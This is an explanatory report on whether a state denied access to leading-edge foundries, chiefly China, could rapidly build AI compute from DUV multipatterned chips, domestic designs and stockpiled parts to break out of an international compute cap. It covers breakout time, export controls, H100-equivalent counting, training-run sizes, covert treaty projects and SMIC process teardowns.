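# Could a State Cut Off from Leading-Edge Foundries Surge AI Compute with Older and Domestic Chips?

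## What is a breakout with older or home-made AI chips?

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. At the frontier, nearly all of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI and packaged with their own memory. Very few factories can make the best accelerators. Most come from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, can build.

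Some proposals for controlling AI internationally rely on that narrow supply. They would impose a compute cap, which limits AI training or the computing power that states may hold or use outside monitoring. A breakout is a rapid move, open or secret, from compliance to enough computing power to defeat the purpose of the cap before other states can react. The question here is whether a state without access to TSMC or a comparable foundry could achieve this by building accelerators with older manufacturing equipment, its own designs and stockpiled foreign parts, whether a cap is already in force or only expected. China is the main case because it is the only state that now makes accelerators at scale under such limits on foundry access.

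### Breakout and breakout time

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* describes it as a state reaching nuclear weapons capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can stop it. Most analysts say a state reaches that capability when it has enough fissile material for one device, and breakout time is how long it needs to get there. Negotiators built the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran around this interval. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the deal limited Iran to 6,104 centrifuges, with 5,060 of them enriching uranium, and to a stock of 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5%. Those limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce one bomb's worth of material to more than a year. The negotiators expected the deal to make breakout slower and less attractive, but not impossible.

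Nuclear breakout time doesn't include turning the fissile material into a metal core and assembling a device, which would take several more months or longer. Similarly, AI breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the target amount of compute is running, and doesn't include the time for any training run.

How much is enough for a breakout is partly a convention, even in the nuclear case. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, plans around a "significant quantity" of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) stresses that this is neither a minimum nor a critical mass (the least material that can sustain a chain reaction), and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Still, the two plutonium figures differ by only a factor of two, because physics determines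 roughly how much material a weapon needs.

Any breakout time for AI depends on a target that somebody has to choose and defend, because compute has no equivalent of the critical mass that a bomb requires. A state with a tenth of the compute it wanted can still train a weaker model, or perhaps the same model much later, and every rack is useful from the day it starts running. The amount of compute that a given capability requires also falls as algorithms improve.

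The essay *AI breakout time*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to an AI pause and identifies other differences from the nuclear case. AI models speed up AI research, whereas enriched uranium does not speed up further enrichment. Iran also started with no bombs, while the world already holds a large and poorly monitored stock of AI chips. The essay therefore recommends planning for a breakout time of two to three years, in the hope that the true figure is at least one. It says one difference helps inspectors, which is that the most advanced lithography machines have only one supplier, while centrifuge parts have suppliers in several countries. A breakout with older chips would test that advantage, since the state would be trying to do without those machines.

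Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rivals that pause AI development while their installed compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch the halted leader. Two years later it would need 5.74 months, even though the capability gap is unchanged. Gan notes that the parameters are illustrative, but the mechanism should hold wherever hardware accumulates during a pause.

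A cap on hardware would slow that clock, and chip factories would then become the main worry. The commentary to *Article VI* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty notes that chips last only a few years while a factory can make them for many, so a state might join the treaty, build a supply chain and leave. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require a departing state to give up or permanently disable its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

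Arms controllers call the secret version a "sneak-out", and it has precedents. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an inspection system designed around declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. (In each case the weapons programme came to light, or the state dropped it, before there was a bomb.)

A state that can buy its chips mostly has to wait for buildings and electricity. The representative case in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) is a lagging state outside the agreement that acquires the chips for a training run at the agreed limit. The paper puts the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre at about 4 months and the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale at 12 months. A state that has to make its own chips needs much longer.

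### From design to server

The Ascend 950, the main accelerator of the Chinese company Huawei in 2026, begins as a design. Engineers specify the circuit, and specialised software turns the specification into a physical layout. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, report that a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer to design, and that each design fits one particular process node. A state that loses access to a foreign foundry therefore cannot simply reuse its existing designs at a domestic one.

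A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, such as 28 nm or 7 nm. The number once measured a feature on the chip but is now only a label, so transistor density is a more reliable guide to how advanced a process is. The research group Epoch AI gives 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3, the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, and about 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips.

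At the foundry, the design becomes a pattern on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Machines deposit material, project the pattern onto it with ultraviolet light and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, repeating this over hundreds of steps. Projecting the pattern is the first weak point for a cut-off state. Leading foundries print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV, at 13.5 nm). SMIC has only deep ultraviolet machines (DUV, at 193 nm), so it makes fine features by multipatterning, which means forming one layer through several exposures or extra processing steps. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional panel on competition with China, also attributes China's weaker chips to its weakness in chipmaking equipment. It adds that China remains the largest market for such equipment despite the restrictions, so imports still cover part of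 the gap.

Workers then cut the wafer into dies and test them. The share that works is the yield, which drops quickly as dies get larger because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, used two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. The 950 uses two of about 400 mm² each, which Epoch AI interprets as a response to SMIC's low yields.

Memory is the other weak point, and at present probably the worse one. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic die and feed it data far faster than ordinary memory. Epoch AI considers HBM the binding constraint on Huawei's output in 2026. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, had begun making a modern grade of HBM in small quantities by August. In October, Hess (2026), in *CXMT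 to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, put its yields at 20% to 30%. A month later, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese firm had HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping HBM from an unidentified source.

Packaging joins logic and memory on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring. China is stronger at this stage. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an industry count that placed 22% of the world's assembly, test and packaging plants in China, although Taiwanese firms dominated the advanced packaging that accelerators need. A failed package can ruin good dies and scarce memory. The finished accelerators are installed in data-centre servers, typically four to eight in each, along with ordinary processors, networking and cooling.

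### Where the controls cut the chain

US-led export controls on China apply at four points in this chain: lithography and other factory equipment, access to foreign foundries, finished chips, and HBM. The dates below come from Grunewald and Phenicie and, for the later steps, from KubeDojo's *The Chip War*.

| Date | Government | What the control covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | AI chips above a performance threshold; foreign foundry access for Chinese AI chip designers; chipmaking equipment and design software |
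| July 2023 | Japan | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | United States | Nvidia's A800 and H800, which the company had designed to pass under the 2022 threshold |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | More DUV lithography machines |
| December 2024 | United States | HBM, with further equipment and software |

The rules on finished chips have since loosened. For a time, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could legally buy was the H20. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a newer US policy that allows sales of the H200, which is estimated to be six times as powerful. Such sales matter to a breakout mainly by adding to the stock of chips available when it starts, because they would presumably end once the breakout became known.

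The controls seem to have limited how many chips China makes more than how advanced they are. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022 without any EUV machines. But a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites an estimate that the controls kept its 7 nm output in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, compared with original plans for hundreds of thousands.

### Three routes that are easy to confuse

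**Mature nodes**, in industry usage, are 28 nm and older. The 2022 US equipment controls start at 16/14 nm for logic chips, according to American Affairs, so they cover a 14 nm factory but not a 28 nm one. The cutoff also has a physical basis, since most foundries switched from flat to fin-shaped transistors at about that point. A state could equip 28 nm factories fairly freely, but their chips would be slower and use more power than chips made on newer nodes. "Older node" is a looser term for anything behind the leading edge, including 14 nm and 7 nm. A big 28 nm industry is therefore poor evidence that a state can make chips like the Ascend.

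SMIC makes **7 nm-class and 5 nm-class chips with DUV** for Huawei. It began volume production of 7 nm-class chips in 2023, five years after TSMC. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade. In *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, James (2026) calls SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry and reports that it ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, which leaves few idle machines for a surge.

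**Domestic designs with foreign parts.** A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei made an estimated 800,000 Ascend chips that year, but much of that output used stockpiled or smuggled parts, so the figure overstates what China's factories can produce on their own. Stockpiled parts can make a surge very fast, but they can be used only once, and Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile runs out in 2026.

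### Counting in H100-equivalents

Different chips can be compared in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated peak computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The conversion divides a chip's rated peak by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The Ascend 950 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a common 8-bit number format, roughly half the H100's rate, so 100,000 of them equal about 50,000 H100e.

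Sources can differ by a factor of two on the speed of the same chip. Epoch AI's comparison implies about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the H100, while *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 4 × 10¹⁵. The higher figure assumes a mode in which the chip skips zeros in the data, and training seldom benefits from it.

The H100e unit also leaves out memory speed, networking and software. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic die and hence the same H100e rating, but the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second to and from its memory, while the 950DT moves 4. Work that has to fetch data constantly will run much slower on the 950PR. Huawei is also well behind Nvidia in software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's H100e count probably overstates its real performance.

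A national total also doesn't show how much compute one developer can use at once. CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, but argued that these totals mattered less than whether China could concentrate enough chips in a single laboratory. It thought China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 chips.

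A rough calculation shows how much these distinctions affect the length of a breakout. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e. At that rate, a state starting from nothing would need about 14 months to reach a million H100e (an arbitrary target), leaving aside the time to build data centres. However, about 510,000 of those chips rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Without them, the rate falls to roughly 500,000 H100e a year and the target would take two years. Counting only chips with Chinese-made HBM, the rate is about 120,000 H100e a year and the target would take more than eight years, though less if Chinese HBM production grows as expected.

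## How much compute would a breakout need?

The million H100e in that calculation was only a round number. How much compute a state needs depends on its goal. It might want to train one model larger than a treaty allows, or one as good as the best in the world. Or it might want to keep pace with its rivals for years, which takes compute both to develop better models and to run them for all their users. A few hundred accelerators are enough to exceed a low treaty limit once, but keeping pace takes millions, and the number rises every year.

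### Chips for a single run

The compute for a training run is the total number of operations it performs. Each chip contributes its peak speed, multiplied by the share of that peak it actually achieves (its utilisation) and by the length of the run. So:

chips = total FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × time)

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s (989 × 10¹² operations per second) in the 16-bit number format. At that speed, it would perform 1.54 × 10²² operations in a 180-day run (about 15.6 million seconds). Real runs achieve much less, because chips break down and sit idle while data arrives or other chips finish their work. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 16,000 of them. At 25% utilisation, which may be more realistic for a state with weaker chips and networking, the run needs the equivalent of about 26,000 H100s.

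| Size of run | H100e needed at 40% utilisation | H100e needed at 25% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | 260 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 26,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 163,000 | 260,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases its H100e ratings on peak 8-bit speed, which is twice the speed in the table. A developer that could train entirely in 8-bit would therefore need half as many chips, but some training steps usually need more precision.

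The smallest run in the table is at the limit set by *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The chips for it would fit in a few dozen servers, so a state wouldn't need a chip industry to do it. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take only about 11 days of Huawei's expected 2026 output, or 11 weeks of the part that uses Chinese-made HBM. At the same utilisation, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take three and a half months of the total output, or more than two years of the part with Chinese-made HBM.

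### How large is a frontier run?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, stated that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This was lower than many outsiders had assumed. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many of these models took far less than 10²⁶. It also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

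So 26,000 H100e looks like a reasonable upper figure for a frontier run today. But Kaplan was describing only most of Anthropic's models, and there may be larger runs there or at other companies. A state without Anthropic's unpublished training methods would also need more operations to get the same model.

The figure is so low because of those methods. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low figure to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in model design, data and training that deliver the same capability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models and tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test, and estimated that this progress improves efficiency about sixfold a year.

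At that rate, a model that now takes 26,000 H100e to train in 180 days would take about 4,300 in a year and 720 in two years. After roughly two years and seven months, the training run would fall below 10²⁴ FLOP. This directly reduces the number of chips needed for a frontier run, at least if the cap holds the frontier still. If other states keep advancing, the frontier moves further away, even as the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls. The effect on a treaty threshold is less direct. Exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP always takes the same number of chips, but a run of that size produces a better model each year. To keep forbidding the same capability, the parties would have to lower the threshold, and each reduction would also lower the number of chips needed to break it.

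How quickly this happens is quite uncertain. The sixfold estimate dates from 2025, and progress may have sped up since then. AP (2026) reported that, according to an independent analysis, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in November 2026 as a year earlier. But some of the gains may not carry over to small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little at small scale and more as training compute grows. In an example with invented numbers, one such innovation improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. If that pattern is common, the yearly saving should be smaller for smaller runs.

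Algorithmic progress also limits how far a state can make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. Suppose it has a fixed stock of chips and a deadline, and must settle on its algorithms when the run starts. For each month it waits, it loses a month of computing but gets better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, the best run length is 1/g. For sixfold annual progress, g is ln 6, or about 1.8 a year, and the best length is 6.7 months. A three-year run on a few thousand chips would therefore be a poor plan for a state that can obtain the new algorithms, and 180 days is close to the best length.

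### Most compute goes elsewhere

A final training run uses only a small part of a frontier developer's compute. Developers find good training methods largely by experiment, and most experiments never lead to a released model. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms, and notes that algorithmic progress depends partly on compute for experiments. So the final run needs less compute partly because developers have already used a lot of it on experiments. A state that can copy the results can skip some of those experiments, but a state that wants to overtake its rivals can't copy what they haven't yet found. Kaplan makes the same qualification and still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

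*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of how a developer might divide its compute. About 64% goes to capabilities research, which includes running experiments, generating data, training stronger models and using existing models to help with all of these. Another 19% serves customers, and the rest is used for safeguards and other research or sits idle. The percentages illustrate a proposed form of public disclosure and don't measure any real company. If a developer with a million H100e divided them this way, a run on 26,000 H100e would use only about 4% of its capabilities research compute.

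Reinforcement learning adds to the compute needed. In this stage a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the model has to generate a great many attempts. The gains can be large. 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's data that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capability. A state that already has a good base model could use reinforcement learning to improve it without another large pretraining run, but it would need chips for the attempts and for the experiments that show which tasks are worth training on.

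Deploying a model also takes compute, perhaps only a little if it helps a few hundred weapons designers, but a great deal if it does much of a country's programming or AI research.

Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, Google's own accelerators, in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is enough for 77 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, even at 25% utilisation. A state would not have to match the world's whole stock to keep up with the leading laboratories, because they use only part of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI found that adding Google's and Meta's laboratories probably still left the total under half, although the leading developers' share is rising.

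### The covert project in *Plan A*

*Plan A*, a scenario published in 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a state with enough compute for frontier runs but far less than its rivals. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but China secretly keeps a project with about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and roughly half go to AI research and development.

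A supplement to the scenario assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, while the United States carries out its own policies well. It estimates that a covert project would then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) before the United States has unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, three times the amount in the scenario, but it doesn't account for detection after the diversion.

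Only a small share of chips would escape detection, because most are in enormous data centres with conspicuous power supplies, and inspectors can trace many of the others through Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips. With a total stock of 200 million H100e, the remaining 1.5% would be 3 million H100e.

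Having fewer chips slows the project, but less than proportionally. The AI Futures Project guesses that with a tenth of the research compute, getting from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Applying the same ratio twice would make a project with a hundredth of the compute 36 times slower. The covert project has about a two-hundredth of the world's research compute, but several developers share that total, so its disadvantage against any one of them is smaller.

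One reader of the scenario calculated that the covert project would reach superintelligence only around 2044, while an unrestrained race would get there in 2031. The reader asked why a project that began about a year away from superintelligence should need more than ten years, especially when the agreement lets it see nearly all legal research. An author replied that progress depends heavily on compute, and the project has very little. The agreement also favours progress through more compute over better algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects.

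The reply is reasonable for the world of *Plan A*, but it depends on the legal projects continuing to grow. Under a treaty that shut down large-scale training everywhere, a programme with 500,000 H100e might be the largest in the world. By the formula above, it could complete a run of almost 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 180 days at 25% utilisation. A stock of that size is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The supplement's estimate covers chips diverted before the deal, so any chips a state's own factories secretly produced afterwards would add to the total.

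Letting legal compute grow makes a small secret project less dangerous, but it also makes an open breakout faster. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because governments could quickly redirect it to the research they had restrained if the agreement collapsed.

### How compute growth shortens the response

Gan's model of a pause addresses that second danger. In the model, the follower needs less time to catch up as compute accumulates. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, diffusion weakens as the gap narrows, so closing a six-month gap takes 12 months at the start of the pause.

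The follower's own research doesn't weaken in this way. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability. With compute doubling every six months, research capacity doubles every year, even while both countries observe the pause. A secret programme that starts after 12 months of pause catches up in 8.61 months. An inspectorate that takes ten months to discover a violation would therefore be too late by that point, although it would have been in time at the beginning of the pause.

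Gan then asks how long both countries would still want the agreement. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find a secret programme sooner, so deterring a violation takes more intensive monitoring. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperation. Gan measures monitoring by the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover an existing violation. In the baseline, deterrence requires a rate of 0.032 at the start of the pause and 0.067 after two years, but the countries will pay for at most 0.056. The required rate reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. The pause in *Plan A* lasts five years.

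The date is sensitive to the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, which is too quick for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost.

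Gan took several of these illustrative inputs from the AI Futures Project's own scenario work and writes that the inputs for how much the two governments value survival and control are not based on evidence. In the model, overtaking the frozen leader also counts as a victory in itself. But in the baseline, a leader that restarts after a full three-year pause still reaches the final level of capability first, so the follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it at once.

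The main doubt is whether a state without access to leading foundries could grow its compute as fast as Gan assumes. Epoch AI finds that total AI chip capacity worldwide has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Gan's doubling time of six months is slightly shorter, even though the worldwide figure includes chips from leading foundries. But when Gan halves the growth of the follower's research capacity, catching up from the start of the pause still takes only 13.3 months instead of 12, because most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas. The delay should grow in a longer pause, when the follower's speed depends more on the chips it has added.

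## How are advanced chips made without EUV lithography?

A state without leading foundries has to print its own chips, and the finer it can print, the more computing power it gets from each wafer. Optics limits how fine a single exposure can be. The machine maker ASML gives the limit as a formula, which for a dense pattern of lines is:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the width of one line plus the gap beside it, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture describes how much light the lens can collect. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the process, such as the light-sensitive coating, and has a physical minimum of 0.25.

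The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises their numerical aperture to 1.35. With 193 nm light and a practical k1 of 0.28, they can print a half-pitch of 40 nm, or a pitch of 80 nm, in one exposure. EUV machines have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but their 13.5 nm light lets them print a half-pitch of about 11.5 nm, or a pitch of about 23 nm. The finest wires in SMIC's N+3 process have a pitch of 32.5 nm, less than half the smallest pitch its DUV machines can print in one exposure.

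### Multipatterning step by step

The simplest way to go below the limit is **litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE)**, which does the basic process twice. Operators coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, expose it through a mask that carries every second line, develop the film, and etch those lines into a hard layer underneath. Then they repeat these steps with a second mask that carries the lines in between. Two sets of lines at an 80 nm pitch become one set at 40 nm.

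LELE requires the second exposure to align precisely with the first. Suppose the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide, but the second set of lines lands 4 nm to one side. The gaps then alternate between 16 and 24 nm, and wires on either side of a narrow gap are more likely to touch.

**Self-aligned double patterning (SADP)** avoids this by forming the new lines on the sides of the old ones. One exposure prints temporary lines called mandrels. A machine deposits a thin film evenly over their tops and sides, and a vertical etch removes the film everywhere except on the sides. A second etch removes the mandrels, leaving two thin walls, called spacers, where each mandrel stood. The spacers protect the material beneath them while a third etch cuts the pattern into the layer below. According to an article on the chip-industry site SemiWiki, SADP is cheaper than LELE because it doubles the lines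 without a second lithography step. The film's thickness controls the spacing, so the process has to deposit and etch the film very precisely.

**Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP)** adds a second round of spacers, using the first spacers as mandrels. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found signs of SAQP in N+3's fins, the upright ridges of silicon that form the transistors. The measurements are consistent with mandrels at a pitch of 128 nm, which a DUV machine can print easily. The first spacers reduce that pitch to 64 nm, and the second reduce it to 32 nm.

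Spacers only produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs wires that stop and start. To make the breaks, operators expose the wafer through a cut mask, which opens small windows over the lines, and then etch away the parts of the lines inside those windows. Cuts that are too close together to print at once need separate masks, so cutting brings back much of the extra exposure and alignment that spacers save.

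A contributor to the SemiWiki forum used images of SMIC's chips to estimate how many exposures their wiring takes. The lowest layer seems to need one self-aligned double patterning exposure and three cuts in N+2, and one self-aligned quadruple patterning exposure and three or four cuts in N+3. The four lowest wiring layers take 14 exposures in N+2 and 14 or 15 in N+3. These are inferences, and Ahmad and Wagner disagree about which method was used for some of the layers. But if the count is roughly right, N+3 needs very few more exposures than N+2, and most of the new difficulty is in controlling the spacers.

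### Why extra steps cost chips and time

A layer that needs five exposures takes about five times as much time on a lithography machine as a layer that needs one, so the same machines finish fewer wafers. The wafer also goes through coating, etching and cleaning again for each exposure, and any of these steps can leave a defect.

Cuts are especially troublesome. At these sizes, a rectangular window prints as an ellipse or even a circle, according to the forum contributor. A rounded cut can leave a horn of metal at the end of a wire, and a misplaced one can damage the wire next to it. Spacers are prone to a different fault called pitch walk, in which mandrels or film that are slightly too wide or too narrow make the gaps between lines uneven in a repeating pattern. Ahmad and Wagner found the finest wires in N+3 alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which they take as a sign of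 SAQP. Even Intel struggled when it tried to use SAQP for volume production of its 10 nm chips, according to Bits&Chips.

One way to make the cuts easier is to form neighbouring lines from different materials, so that an etch can remove one and leave the other. The windows can then be larger, and fewer masks are needed. *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, by a forum contributor, describes such a process from a patent by SiCarrier, a Chinese equipment maker. According to the patent, three exposures could produce wiring at a pitch of 28 nm, although the contributor thinks four would be more reasonable for real circuits.

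Multipatterning may not cost more than EUV per layer. The SemiWiki article, using 2021 cost estimates, calculates that two DUV exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure and use half the energy. It also estimates that four DUV exposures cost less than two EUV exposures, which it expects EUV to need at the tightest pitches because of random variation in the printed pattern. But these figures cover only patterning and exclude chips lost to defects, which are probably the larger expense for SMIC.

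### What the teardowns found

SMIC publishes little about its best processes, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories that cut its chips open and measure them. The N+1 process first turned up in a Bitcoin-mining chip, as TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that its gates and wires were spaced only as tightly as those in TSMC's 10 nm process, and its fins were further apart. It still had 89 million transistors per square millimetre, about as many as the first 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, because SMIC had used shorter cells (the standard building blocks of circuits) and left less space between them.

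SMIC's N+2 process appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights measured the pitches of the chip's gates, fins and lower wiring and identified the process as 7 nm. The features were smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than those of the 5 nm chips TechInsights had examined.

Observers then spent months guessing whether Huawei's next processor, the Kirin 9030, would use a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, a scaled-down version of the 7 nm process that still fell well short of commercial 5 nm.

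In the table, the density for N+1 comes from Jones, the density for TSMC's N3P comes from Epoch AI, and other measurements and projections come from Ahmad and Wagner. The N+2 density is calculated from its cell dimensions, which the SemiAnalysis teardown gives relative to N+3.

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Finest wiring pitch (nm) | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
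| SMIC N+1 | – | – | – | 89 |
| SMIC N+2 | 63 | 252 | 40 | about 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 32.5 | 113 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 | about 40 | 108 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 54 | 198 | – | 138 |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 53 | 170 | about 34 | 164 |
| TSMC N3P | – | – | – | 224 |

Whether N+3 counts as a "7 nm", "6 nm" or "5 nm" process depends on which measurement is used. A post on SemiWiki gives typical wiring pitches of 36 to 38 nm for 7 nm processes and 30 to 32 nm for 5 nm ones. N+3's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, which almost qualifies as 5 nm. That is tighter than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's latest laptop processors, which come from a far more advanced process. Intel can use a looser pitch because it has moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, leaving more room at the front. But N+3's finest wires only make connections within a cell. The wires between cells have a pitch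 of 40 nm, which is loose even for a 7 nm process.

Measured by transistor density, which takes in the whole cell, N+3 is slightly ahead of TSMC's N6 and about 18% below the 138 million transistors per square millimetre that Ahmad and Wagner treat as equivalent to TSMC's N5. "6 nm" is therefore a fair description of its density, "7 nm-class" describes the family of processes it belongs to, and "5 nm" is wrong. Some of the confusion comes from forecasts. In *Huawei, the leader in Chinese semiconductor development*, Nenni shared a 2025 Korean press report that SMIC was expected to start 5 nm production the following year with a yield of around 30%, but the chips that arrived were N+3.

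The Kirin 9030 is also easier to make than an AI accelerator because it is smaller, at about 140 mm², or roughly a third of the size of one Ascend 950 logic die. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that yields would be too low for N+3 to be viable for data-centre chips. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the Ascend 950 and its 2027 successor, the 960, as N+3 products. The two views are compatible if "viable" means profitable. A state attempting a breakout could accept losses that would ruin an ordinary chip company, although every failed die would still use up scarce factory time.

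Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group, because the government told it to.

### How far can DUV go?

In principle, DUV could go well beyond N+3. SAQP divides the pitch of a single exposure by four, so 80 nm becomes 20 nm. *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning* gives a minimum pitch of 19 nm. Wiring in 3 nm processes typically has a 21 to 24 nm pitch, so DUV machines could print lines fine enough for it. Jones made the same argument in 2022, but expected an all-DUV 5 nm or 3 nm process to be expensive and highly restrictive for designers, partly because of the number of cuts.

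TSMC's experience supports that caution. In 2019 it published an image of a DUV-only version of the lowest wiring layer in its 5 nm process. The layer took five exposures, and the forum contributor thinks the cuts came out badly misshapen. This version also seems to have had a 35 nm pitch, compared with 28 nm in the process TSMC put into production.

Ahmad and Wagner work out what a future N+4 might require. SMIC could remove one of the five wiring tracks in each cell, which would make the cell about 15% shorter. But the wires that link the cells would then have to be packed at a pitch of about 35 nm, which is too tight for double patterning, so SMIC would have to use SAQP on another layer. It could also reduce the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm, as Intel did without EUV. Each change looks feasible alone, but together they leave less room for error. Ahmad and Wagner expect the step to N+4 to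 be harder, slower and more expensive than the step to N+3.

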